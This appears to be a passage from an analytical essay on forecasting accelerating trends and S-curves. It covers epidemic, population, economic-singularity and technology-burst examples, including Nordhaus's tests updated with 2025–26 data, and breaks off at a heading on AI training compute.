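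An epidemic model was fitted to the number of active COVID-19 cases in Spain from 1 to 29 March 2020. The Bayesian method used gives a range of parameter values compatible with the data, each with its probability, instead of a single best set. The model reproduced the past well, but gave only a 26% chance that infections would peak under the existing measures. In the other 74%, the lockdown merely slowed them. The peak came around 18 April. Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, changing the conditions on which the forecast rested, so the outcome doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong.

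Castro and colleagues also fitted their model to complete, noise-free data from a simulation in which the lockdown failed. The fitted model still gave the lockdown a 3% chance of succeeding and allowed a wide range of future paths, so poor records were not the main problem. More days of data did not always narrow the range. Three weeks after Spain's real peak, their forecasts of when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 were still spread over about three months.

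In Spain's epidemic, the growth curve bent whether or not a peak was coming. A slowdown is therefore weak evidence of a nearby ceiling, since growth may only be shifting to a slower exponential. Epidemics close to the threshold between spreading and dying out are an extreme case, because small changes in behaviour reverse the outcome. A technology without such a threshold may be easier to forecast, though feedback in research could create one, like the threshold in Sandberg's growth law where the exponent φ equals 1.

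### The damping force that early data don't contain

The shortfall formula assumes a logistic curve, on which the brake comes on gradually from the beginning. Stuart Armstrong, one of Sandberg's co-authors, argues in an earlier post, *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, that this assumption hides the main difficulty. An S-shaped curve of any kind follows a growth law of the form

X′ = g · H(X) · X

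where H is the damping term. It equals 1 when X is near zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For a logistic curve H = 1 − X/K, a straight line, but real processes may brake much earlier or later than that. The forecaster has to work out how H will fall from data collected while H is still almost exactly 1.

In some cases, even perfect early data cannot reveal the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues give the example H = min(1, 2 − 2X/K), which keeps growth exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and then slows it. Two such curves with ceilings of 2 and 5 coincide until they reach 1, so no number of readings before then can tell them apart, and the gap in the table above is zero instead of 50%. Fitting a logistic curve to those readings will still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate's precision comes from assuming that the curve is logistic.

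A late slowdown is plausible wherever different causes govern the start and end of growth. The first buyers of a new technology are often enthusiasts, and their behaviour may be no guide to how many ordinary customers will follow. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an infection in a population divided into groups of 10% and 90%. Two quite different sets of assumptions about immunity and incubation produced the same case curve for 18 days, after which the curves diverged widely.

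If a speed-up in AI came from a new S-curve on top of older growth, forecasters would have to estimate a second damping term for the new curve from fewer readings.

### Modis's claim that only a tenfold gain remains

Modis draws a much firmer conclusion from the same mathematics, arguing that all natural growth follows S-curves because its rate depends on both the growth already achieved and the growth still to come. In his view, an exponential trend is always the early part of an S-curve whose ceiling is not yet visible. He accepts that S-curves can follow one another, but says that slow periods separate them and that a larger S-curve eventually limits the whole series.

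Modis then tries to locate Kurzweil's knee on the S-curve. At 13% of the ceiling, the exponential lies 15% above the logistic curve (equivalently, the logistic lies 13% below the exponential), a gap Modis thinks nobody could overlook. He therefore places any trend that still looks exponential below that level. *There Will Be No Singularity* sets the lower bound at 10% of a process's final size, arguing that a smaller process cannot have a very serious impact on society, and compares it to a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. A trend now at its knee would therefore grow by a further factor of between 7 and 10 before reaching its ceiling.

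His 2012 chapter widens the range to between 7 and 14, using three examples. American oil production was at 7% of its estimated ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport. He estimates that world population was at 8% of its ceiling when its growth took off. The number of transistors on a chip was at about 12.5% of its ceiling in 2012.

Physical growth does stop somewhere, but the lower and upper bounds on how much remains have very different support. If a trend is logistic but shows no deviation from an exponential, it has probably reached less than 13% of its ceiling. That implies at least a sevenfold gain ahead but sets no upper limit. The upper limit comes entirely from the seedling comparison, which assumes that a technology starts to matter only when it is near its final size.

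Modis's own example of microprocessors contradicts this. He expected the number of transistors per chip to increase less than eightfold from its 2012 level, when Intel was about to release Poulson, a processor with 3.1 billion of them. Intel's 1993 Pentium had 3.1 million, about 0.01% of the highest ceiling Modis allowed, yet personal computers were already changing offices and homes. A forecaster who took 1993 for the knee and expected a tenfold gain would have been too low by a factor of a hundred by 2012.

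He also calculated the 12.5% by assuming that three more generations of chips remained, each with at most twice as many transistors as the one before. The figure therefore depends on the ceiling he expected and is not evidence for it.

In his published reply to the chapter, Kurzweil objects that Modis tests the wrong quantities. He argues that the number of people who use a technology must level off, and that transistors per chip reflect only one method of computing. His own measure, calculations per second per dollar, had not slowed in his data up to 2008, and he puts its physical limit trillions of times higher. Both men therefore expect an eventual ceiling, but they disagree about its height by a factor of at least a hundred billion, and fitting a curve to the existing data could not settle the disagreement.

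### How Modis's dated forecasts turned out

Unlike many critics of Kurzweil, Modis gave dates and numbers. The table compares the main forecasts in the 2012 chapter with later events.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Growth of the US economy slows progressively from 2013 | About 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, after 1.8% from 2000 to 2012 |
| Internet use has levelled off at 72% of people in the US, will rise little above 67% in the EU and will stop at 33% elsewhere for the time being | Above 90% in the US and the EU and above 60% elsewhere by 2024 |
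| Transistors per chip rise less than eightfold and level off by the late 2020s | Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, about thirty times as many as Poulson |
| The next world-changing milestone comes around 2033 | Modis now counts AI as that milestone and dates it to 2023 |

All three measured trends outgrew Modis's forecasts of a ceiling or slowdown. The chip comparison is imperfect, because he plotted Intel processors and the M3 Max also includes a large graphics unit. Still, a thirtyfold rise in eleven years means doubling about every two and a quarter years, close to the old pace. Modis expected growth in internet use outside the rich countries to pick up eventually, but only after about a decade of slow growth. Instead, the number of users worldwide rose from roughly 1 billion in 2005 to 2 billion in 2010 and 3 billion in 2015.

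He also predicted, from data up to 1988, that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the United States during the 1990s, when many people expected far worse. Later counts followed his curve closely until 1995, after which AIDS deaths fell. An early fit can therefore succeed, but this success doesn't help us tell in advance which fits will.

Modis's longest-running forecast concerns change in general. He treats the gap between major milestones as a measure of how much change each one brought, with shorter gaps meaning more change. A logistic pattern fitted to his 28 milestones put the next two in 2033 and 2078, while an exponential pattern put the next three in 2009, 2015 and 2018. By his count, none of those three occurred, and in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) took this as confirmation that there would be no singularity. Modis (2024) still forecast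 the next two milestones for 2033 and 2078.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, then counted AI as a new milestone and moved the next one to about 2050. His latest update, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years before the logistic forecast and well after the exponential ones. The AI milestone came 28 years after the internet milestone, which had come 46 years after the one before it. By Modis's measure, change was still accelerating, though less sharply than the exponential pattern required.

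The estimated date of the fastest change has also moved, from the mid-1990s in the 2012 fit to around 2021 in the 2026 paper. The two fits use different lists of milestones, so the dates are not directly comparable, but the shift is what one would expect from the bias that places the inflection point near the present. In 2002 Modis forecast that change was about to start slowing, and in 2026 he writes that it may soon do so. He could be right this time, but the fitted curve is poor evidence for it.

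### Evidence from outside the curve

Knowing the limit in advance helps a forecaster most, because early data fail to reveal it. For example, a share of a population cannot exceed 100%, and a genome has a fixed number of letters. If growth is logistic, the exponential that matches its early phase reaches the limit just as actual growth reaches half the limit, which is the inflection point. The forecaster can therefore estimate the date of the inflection point by extending the exponential to the known limit. If growth instead stays exponential up to half the limit and only then slows, as in the example from Sandberg and colleagues, the inflection point comes one doubling time earlier than this method gives. A tenfold error in the limit matters more, moving the estimated date by 3.3 doubling times.

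The limit often depends on something uncertain. In a simple epidemic, let R₀ be the number of people each infected person infects at the start. New infections start to decline once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune. That share is half if R₀ is 2 and three quarters if it is 4, and nobody knows R₀ well early in an outbreak.

Knowing the mechanism behind growth can help in estimating an unknown limit. Sandberg and colleagues ran 500 simulations, each with five noisy readings from a logistic curve before its inflection point. The true ceiling was 1. Their estimates averaged 0.88 when they also had to infer the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because their method began by treating all ceilings from 0 to 2 as equally likely, so an estimate that ignored the data would have averaged exactly 1.

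Knowing what limits growth is more useful for predicting where it will stop than knowing the growth rate. If performance rises because spending doubles every year, growth must slow when investors can no longer double their spending, unless something else starts driving it. Analysts can detect this limit from budgets and supplies while the performance curve still looks exponential.

A forecaster can also ask how often similar trends lasted. Suppose that three in ten comparable speed-ups continued, giving a new one a 30% starting chance of doing the same. If the alternative is a logistic curve now at 5% of its ceiling, a reading that exactly matches the exponential curve, with a 20% standard error, raises that chance only to about 31%, assuming normally distributed errors. With such weak evidence, the estimate depends almost entirely on the record of past trends and on which of them the forecaster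 counts as comparable.

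## Population and economic output over the long run

### The population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

In 1960 three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois fitted a growth curve to two thousand years of world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is almost exactly the hyperbola C/(T − t), for which the exponent would be 1. The denominator reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, and on that day the formula gives an infinite population. The date had a statistical uncertainty of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke, but the acceleration was real.

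The 24 published estimates used as data, for dates from the time of Christ to 1958, typically lay within about 7% of the curve. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that, from the evidence of their day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They expected their own forecast to be accurate to within about ten years because it reached only 4% beyond their last data point. But that percentage is based on calendar years since Christ. The formula requires the population to grow tenfold between 1958 and 2020, while the previous tenfold rise on the same curve took about 640 years.

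The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% | below 1% |

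Actual population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, faster than the formula predicted. It then declined and fell below the formula's rate around 1975. Sandberg's review also dates the departure from hyperbolic growth to the 1970s. The population itself stayed above the curve for about two more decades. In 1994, halfway to doomsday, it was still ahead of schedule, as Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* Someone who compared only the totals would have kept confirming the forecast for nearly thirty years after the acceleration ended.

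This is the clearest case of a long acceleration that ended soon after someone described it. The formula's close fit gave no warning, but people in 1960 could have known the biological limit on population growth. From about 2002, the formula requires growth above 4% a year, roughly the fastest any country has sustained through births alone. A demographer could have predicted that the curve would have to fail by about then, but not that it would fail thirty years earlier.

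Von Foerster and colleagues made their forecast of an infinite population conditional on growth continuing as before, as their subtitle states. They used it to argue for limiting families to just above two children. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and have a little over two today. Birth rates fell much as they had hoped, though not through the worldwide control mechanism they imagined.

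### Why more people once meant faster growth

Von Foerster and colleagues attributed the acceleration to cooperation. People who can communicate work together against nature, so a larger population may improve everyone's chances. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer built a related idea into an economic model. Sandberg gives a short version with three assumptions.

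The first is that output Y depends on technology A and on the number of people L:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

Here α is between 0 and 1 and reflects the fixed supply of land, which makes output rise less than proportionally with the number of workers.

The second assumption is that output per person always returns to subsistence level. When people produce more than they need, more children survive and the population grows until the surplus is gone. Population therefore rises in proportion to A^((1−α)/α). If α is one third, a 10% improvement in technology eventually supports 21% more people at the same output per person.

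The third assumption concerns ideas:

A′ = BLA

Every person has the same small chance of making a discovery, everyone can use it, and it improves existing technology by a percentage. Putting the three together gives

L′ = [B(1−α)/α] · L²

This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate doubles when the population doubles. Von Foerster and colleagues had already fitted nearly the same law without using any economics.

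Kremer also looked for evidence that did not depend on the long-run population series. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further before Europeans reconnected them around 1500. The regions fit this prediction. The Old World was the most densely populated and technically advanced, and the inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions make a small sample, and they differed in more than size, for example in which plants and animals people could domesticate. Still, the comparison gives the mechanism some support beyond what the population series alone can provide.

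In the loop, people produce ideas, and the resulting output supports more people. Falling birth rates broke the second link. As countries grew richer, families had fewer children, so extra output raised incomes instead of population. If population stays constant, technology in Kremer's third equation still grows, but at the constant rate BL, so growth is exponential instead of hyperbolic. If discoveries also become harder to make as technology advances, that rate falls.

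Alexander (2019) calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled. In his account, industrial machinery partly made up for slower population growth, but economies still turned output into new researchers more slowly. He adds that AI might restore the link between output and researchers if money could buy artificial researchers.

In a more optimistic reading, which Sandberg attributes to Francis Heylighen, parents now invest more in fewer children, who contribute more to technology, so the acceleration could continue without a growing population. So far, though, growth in world output has slowed, from nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 to closer to 3% since. Growth per person slowed too, so the greater investment in each child hasn't made up for the smaller number of children.

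### Several growth eras or one long process

Whether the slower growth since 1973 is a pause or the norm depends on how one reads the earlier record. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes a few eras of steady growth separated by abrupt changes. In his fit, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy doubled every 909 years, and the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years. The world economy has never grown as fast as that industrial rate. Hanson models the present as a mixture of farming and industry, with the transition to industry still incomplete.

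In each new era, the economy grew between 140 and 250 times as fast as in the one before. Another change of the same size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson regards this as weak evidence, and it is, because it extrapolates from only two changes.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fits a single process to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In this model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks push it above or below that tendency, and their effects carry forward. In the model's median path, output becomes infinite in 2047.

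In Roodman's model, the slow growth since the 1970s is a run of bad luck in a process that normally accelerates. In Hanson's model, growth is normally steady within an era, and the next acceleration would come as a break from the trend. A century of steady growth would therefore be strong evidence against Roodman's model but almost none against Hanson's.

The shocks in Roodman's model are independent, which may make his projected date too early. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fast and slow periods tend to persist, so the present slow period should delay the date by at least twenty to forty years. The commenter also thinks population growth may have driven the historical acceleration. If so, the delay could be indefinite, because a model based only on output cannot account for the loss of that driver.

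The two models differ on whether growth sped up during the farming era. In Hanson's model, the growth rate stayed at about 0.08% a year for thousands of years, whereas in a hyperbolic model it rose throughout. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that the ancient data are too poor to show which is right. Nobody counted the world's population or output in 5000 BC, and many of the figures are little more than informed guesses.

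Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million people for AD 1, but most later estimates lie between 170 and 300 million. If the population was 450 million in 1500, a starting figure of 170 million implies average growth of 0.065% a year, while 300 million implies 0.027%. An error in the starting figure can therefore change the growth rate by more than a factor of two. The 7% deviation in *Doomsday* measured how closely the published estimates followed the curve, so it doesn't show how accurate those estimates were.

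The rise in growth since the eighteenth century does not depend on these guesses, because the later figures are much better. The Industrial Revolution therefore still counts as a large acceleration, but Garfinkel's objection undermines the claim that it was part of a regular pattern that can predict when the next one will come.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The Yale economist William Nordhaus studied a feedback loop that doesn't need population growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he examines whether the US economy shows signs of approaching a singularity. The details here follow the paper's 2017 version.

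Whether faster growth lasts depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, above all labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, a fall in the price of capital leads firms to buy so much more of it that its share of their costs rises. When it is below 1, that share falls, and the slowly growing inputs limit economic growth however cheap computing becomes.

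Suppose the elasticity is above 1 and computers improve at a constant rate h. Capital's share of income then approaches 100%, and output growth approaches

g = h + s · Y/K

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, Y is output and K is the capital stock. The ratio Y/K itself grows at the rate h. If h is 10%, the second term doubles about every seven years. Growth keeps accelerating, although output stays finite at every date. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post by Hanson, points out that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

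The acceleration is slow to appear. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and computers that improve by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart only after about seventy years. By then wages were rising very fast, although workers' share of income was approaching zero.

| What Nordhaus tested | Sign of acceleration | Result, with data to about 2015 |
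|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous: his estimates for 1948–2014 run from 0.66 to 1.12 |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Positive: up nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
| Capital stock relative to output | Rising faster and faster | Negative: slowly falling since 1960 |
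| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Positive, but slow |
| Productivity outside the IT industries | Accelerating, if official figures miss improvements in IT | Negative: no general acceleration in 1987–2014 |

Nordhaus places the singularity at the point where output growth exceeds 20% a year. In his simulation, this happens when capital's share of income passes 80%. If the share keeps rising at its recent pace, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years, while information capital would take more than a century to become that dominant. He concludes that the singularity "is not near".

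The projected dates are weaker evidence than the test results because a straight-line projection assumes a constant pace, while the hypothesis being tested is that the pace will pick up. The century figure therefore reflects how slowly the two shares were moving in 2015 and does not limit how fast they could move later.

The capital-output test is doubtful for another reason. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates Nordhaus's work every month, omits the test because each unit of capital in an automated economy would probably produce more and more output, lowering the ratio. Nordhaus uses quality-adjusted capital figures, which make a rise more likely. But in his equations even the adjusted ratio climbs towards a fixed limit, so the accelerating rise he looks for would not last.

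Nordhaus's sixth test addresses the complaint that official statistics overlook the benefits of digital technology. If statisticians underestimated the improvement in the computers that airlines use, airlines would seem to produce much more from the same inputs, and their measured productivity would jump. Nordhaus found no such pattern across industries. The test cannot detect gains that go straight to consumers, such as free services or better phone cameras, so he estimates their effect separately. Consumers' IT purchases come to about 2.5% of the economy, and he supposes that official figures understate their productivity growth by as much as 10% a year. The 2017 version of his paper puts the resulting error in overall growth at 0.025 percentage points, but multiplying the two figures gives 0.25 points, a quarter of the productivity growth he reports for 2000–14. Even an error this large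 would hide an acceleration only if it were growing, because a constant error leaves the trend in growth unchanged.

Nordhaus also compared prices and spending in 89 categories of US consumption since 1929 to check whether spending moves towards the goods whose production improves fastest. On the whole, people spent a slightly smaller share of their money on things whose prices fell quickly, which has slowed the growth of total consumption by around 0.1% a year. Information technology was a partial exception, since its share of spending rose as its prices fell.

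### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Productivity has improved since Nordhaus wrote, but it isn't clearly accelerating. US output per hour outside farming grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised official figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). It grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports faster growth in that quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6%. But it also reports that the bureau had just raised its figure for the previous quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%, so a single quarter is a poor guide.

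Averages over longer periods are more informative. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. This could be the start of a lasting increase in growth, but the recent rate is close to the average since 1947 and below that of the surge from 1995 to 2004, so it could also be ordinary variation.

Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If everything else counts as capital income, capital's share is now 47%. At Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% around 2096, almost exactly when he expected. The record low is therefore roughly in line with the old trend rather than a break from it.

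Wages also don't fit his model well. In his simulation, workers' share of income falls while their pay eventually rises sharply. Real hourly pay in the United States rose by only 1.0% over the past four quarters. A falling share and slow pay growth could have other causes, such as higher profit margins, but they could also be a very early stage of the process he describes.

The Stanford tracker gives mixed evidence on whether information capital is taking over the capital stock. Software and research have continued their long rise as a share of all business capital, and software has recently grown as a share of that group. Information-processing equipment has also grown as a share of business equipment, but this is the weakest evidence of the three because the share has only returned to its level in the early 2000s.

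In its July 2026 update, the tracker rates twelve indicators by comparing each with a range simulated from its behaviour before 2020. Two count as strong evidence of an economic transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The three measures of growth, which are output, labour productivity and total factor productivity, are all neutral. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Interest rates were also neutral in an earlier version but later moved to mild. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds "no decisive evidence" overall.

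The two strong ratings go to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in business capital, both of which have been rising for a long time. Because the simulated range assumes that each trend stopped in 2010, an indicator that kept rising at its old pace can earn a strong rating without having sped up. That assumption makes sense for recording how far the economy has moved towards automation, but it makes the ratings much weaker evidence of acceleration than their label suggests.

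### Why national statistics react late

National productivity depends on both how good a technology is and how much of the economy uses it. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI played a part in 4.1% of US working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025. If it made those hours 25% more productive, output per hour in the whole economy would be about 1.4% higher. Because that gain would have built up over two or three years, it would add roughly half a percentage point to yearly growth, less than the difference between the 2024 and 2025 growth rates.

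Use has probably grown since then, but a more capable system doesn't raise output immediately. Firms have to learn what it can do and reorganise work around it, which took years or decades with steam and electricity. If one stage of production speeds up and the next does not, unfinished work piles up between them. A programmer who writes code twice as fast won't double a company's output if testing and sales take as long as before.

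A real change in growth takes time to distinguish from noise. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year by about one percentage point around its average. A lasting rise of half a point would equal twice the standard error of the average only after sixteen years, and a rise of two points after one year. These figures assume that the old average is known exactly and that each year's growth is independent of the last, so detection would take longer in practice.

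The figures for 2026 are therefore good evidence that AI has not already produced explosive growth in the United States. They are weak evidence about systems released in the past year or two, because those systems would have barely affected the figures so far, whether or not AI progress is accelerating.

Individual industries may show an effect sooner. In early 2026, Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology had risen in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He concluded that AI is making "a large contribution to productivity growth" (Fortune, 2026). Brown acknowledges that earlier job cuts in the sector were probably a correction of overhiring during the pandemic, but notes that the cuts continued through a boom. His inference is plausible, though a rise in output with fewer staff does not show that AI is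 the cause. The rise could also be a one-time jump, if firms replace workers once and productivity then levels off.

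## Past technology bursts that faded and trends that lasted

National output averages over a whole economy, but many single technologies can be measured directly. For several of them, the rate of change rose sharply and then slowed again. The times in the table show how long each quantity took to double or, for the genome, how long its cost took to halve.

| Measure | Before | During the burst | After |
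|---|---|---|---|
| US internet backbone traffic | 12 months (1990–94) | 3.7 months (1995–96) | about 12 months (1997–2001) |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | 20 months (2001–07) | 5 months (2007–11) | 33 months (2011–22) |
| Clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors | 4 years (1978–93) | 21 months (1993–2002) | about 21 years (2002–24) |
| US output per hour | 1.5% a year (1973–95) | about 3% a year (1995–2004) | about 1.5% a year (2004–19) |
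| Computing used to train the largest AI systems | about 2 years (before 2012) | 3.4 months, by OpenAI's estimate (2012–17) | 5 to 6 months |

### Internet traffic in 1995 and 1996

In December 1994, the publicly funded NSFNET, then the main American internet backbone (a long-distance network that connects local ones), carried 16.3 terabytes of data. Two years later, the country's backbones together carried about 1,500 terabytes, according to *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* by Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T. The 1994 figure leaves out commercial networks, which were already taking over traffic from NSFNET, so the true rise was probably somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest.

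In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1999), Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the burst in internet traffic to millions of new users and to web browsers, which filled pages with pictures that needed far more data than text. Each change could raise traffic enormously, but only once. By 1997 traffic was again doubling every year, from a level about 23 times higher than the old trend would have reached.

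Many people missed the slowdown in internet traffic growth. In April 1998 the US Commerce Department reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Coffman and Odlyzko traced the claim to a company's white paper with no data later than 1996. Reed Hundt, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, wrote that data traffic was still doubling every 90 days in 1999. Late in 2000 James Crowe, who ran the network company Level 3, used a doubling time of three or four months to argue that the supply of optical fibre could not meet demand. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) recounts Odlyzko's later estimate that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere.

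Some of the confusion came from mixing up traffic and capacity. Odlyzko (2010) explains that executives at UUNet, a large backbone company, were mostly describing growth in their own network's capacity. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that backbone capacity rose four- or fivefold between mid-1996 and the end of 1997, while traffic through the public exchange points, where networks hand data to each other, rose only 2.5-fold. They suggest that companies may have built capacity expecting the earlier growth to continue. Investment can therefore keep surging after growth in demand has slowed, so it is poor evidence that a burst is still under way.

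At the time, anyone could have checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The exchange points published their traffic online, and the figures showed roughly annual doubling from late 1996. Another check was to estimate traffic from the number of users. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that 20 million home accounts, each online for 25 hours a month and receiving 5,000 bits per second, produced about 1,000 terabytes a month. They expected offices to generate at least as much again. At the claimed rate, monthly traffic would have reached about 19,000 terabytes by the end of 1997, and nobody could have identified the users generating it.

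By 2000, the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months had become absurd. Odlyzko calculates in *Internet growth* that six years of such growth would have multiplied traffic by almost 17 million. Each of 500 million users would have had to run a connection of 1.5 million bits per second day and night, when most had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second.

Traffic from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss academic network with established users, grew by a steady 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001, and tripling the link's capacity caused only a brief spurt. SWITCH had also grown steadily through the arrival of the web. This supports the view that newcomers caused much of the burst, so growth had to slow once most of them had joined.

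Coffman and Odlyzko recognised the burst correctly but overestimated how long the slower trend would last, expecting traffic to keep doubling every year for the next decade. Odlyzko's *Internet Traffic Growth* still found growth close to that rate in 2003, but by 2008 he put it at 50 to 60% a year.

Kurzweil's chart *Internet Data Traffic, Bytes per Year* draws on Odlyzko's data. From 1990 to 2001 traffic doubled every 8.4 months on average, which is slower than it grew during the burst and faster than it grew in the years before and after.

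### DNA sequencing after 2007

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. Sequencing a human genome there cost about $95 million in September 2001, $7 million in October 2007, $7,700 in October 2011 and $525 in May 2022, when the series ends.

The burst came from a change of method. The older machines read up to a few hundred DNA fragments at a time, while the new ones read millions. NHGRI's centres began to switch around the start of 2008, and the cost of sequencing a genome fell thirtyfold in fifteen months. Makers improved the new machines for several years, but no comparable change of method followed. One company, Illumina, also came to dominate the market, which gave it less reason to cut prices.

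Forecasters expected the fast decline in genome sequencing costs to last slightly longer than it did. In January 2012, the instrument maker Life Technologies promised a $1,000 genome by the end of that year. NHGRI's average cost per genome was still about $6,600 in October and did not fall to roughly $1,200 until late 2015.

By 2011 almost all sequencing had moved from the old method to the new one, and no successor was close to replacing the new machines in large centres. An observer who knew this had reason to expect a slowdown, though not to predict its exact date. Biocompare's *Cutting the Cost of Sequencing* points out that laboratories must also prepare samples and analyse the data, and cheaper sequencing doesn't by itself make those stages cheaper.

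Sequencing costs have fallen more slowly since the burst than they did before it, but they have stayed well below the earlier trend. If the cost had kept halving every 20 months from October 2007, a genome would have cost around $14,000 to $17,000 in May 2022, about thirty times the actual figure. The slow period may have ended, because later in 2022 manufacturers announced machines meant to sequence a genome for $100 or $200.

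### Processor clock speeds up to the mid-2000s

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it performs per second. Intel's first Pentium ran at 66 million cycles per second (66 MHz) in 1993, and a Pentium 4 passed 3 billion (3 GHz) in late 2002. Intel had expected the Pentium 4 design to reach 10 GHz eventually, and in February 2001 its technology chief, Pat Gelsinger, forecast processors of 10 to 30 GHz within ten years. Intel reached 3.8 GHz in 2004 and cancelled a 4 GHz model that autumn. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 GHz, but only in short bursts on some of its cores.

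Heat stopped the climb. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly proportional to

C · V² · f

where C is its electrical capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. For decades, each new generation of chips shrank a transistor's dimensions to about 0.7 of their previous size. This reduced C and V by the same factor and allowed f to rise by 1.4. Each transistor then used half as much power, and twice as many fitted into the same area, so the heat per square centimetre stayed the same. But engineers could not keep lowering the voltage, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With V fixed, the same shrinkage doubles the heat per square centimetre.

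In the same speech, Gelsinger warned that if trends continued, chips would produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by 2005. He treated this as a challenge for engineers, but it was also the best available forecast of where clock speeds would stop rising. The first Pentium used about 15 watts and the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 used 115, close to the most heat an ordinary fan could remove from a desktop computer. A forecaster who plotted watts instead of clock speed would have seen the limit several years ahead.

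After clock speeds stopped rising, processors kept improving in other ways. Intel sold processors with two cores from 2005 and later many more, so total computing power kept rising for programs that could divide their work. Growth in the speed of a single sequence of instructions collapsed, but growth in the number of transistors barely changed.

### US productivity from 1995 to 2004

The economist John Fernald found that US productivity growth slowed around 2004, before the financial crisis, so the crisis cannot have started the slowdown. In his 2014 analysis, the slowdown was concentrated in industries that make information technology or use it heavily, which had also driven the earlier surge. Chip prices had fallen unusually fast in the late 1990s, and retailers, wholesalers and banks had reorganised their work around computers. A shop gains a great deal from replacing its paper stock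 records, but it can make that change only once.

Economists at the time had good reasons for optimism. Output per hour rose by about 4% in both 2002 and 2003, even though investment in technology had collapsed after the stock market bubble. In 2004 Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh, who had studied the surge closely, projected that output per hour would grow by 2.6% a year over the following decade, but it grew by only about 1.5% a year.

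Of the five bursts, this one would have been the hardest to recognise as temporary while it was happening. The best warning sign was that quality-adjusted computer prices fell much more slowly in the mid-2000s than in the late 1990s. This mattered because the projection depended on how quickly technology prices would keep falling. But the sign was ambiguous, because firms could still have been learning to use equipment they had already bought. Productivity growth was also at its fastest shortly before it faded, so recent data were misleading.

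### The 3.4-month doubling of AI training compute

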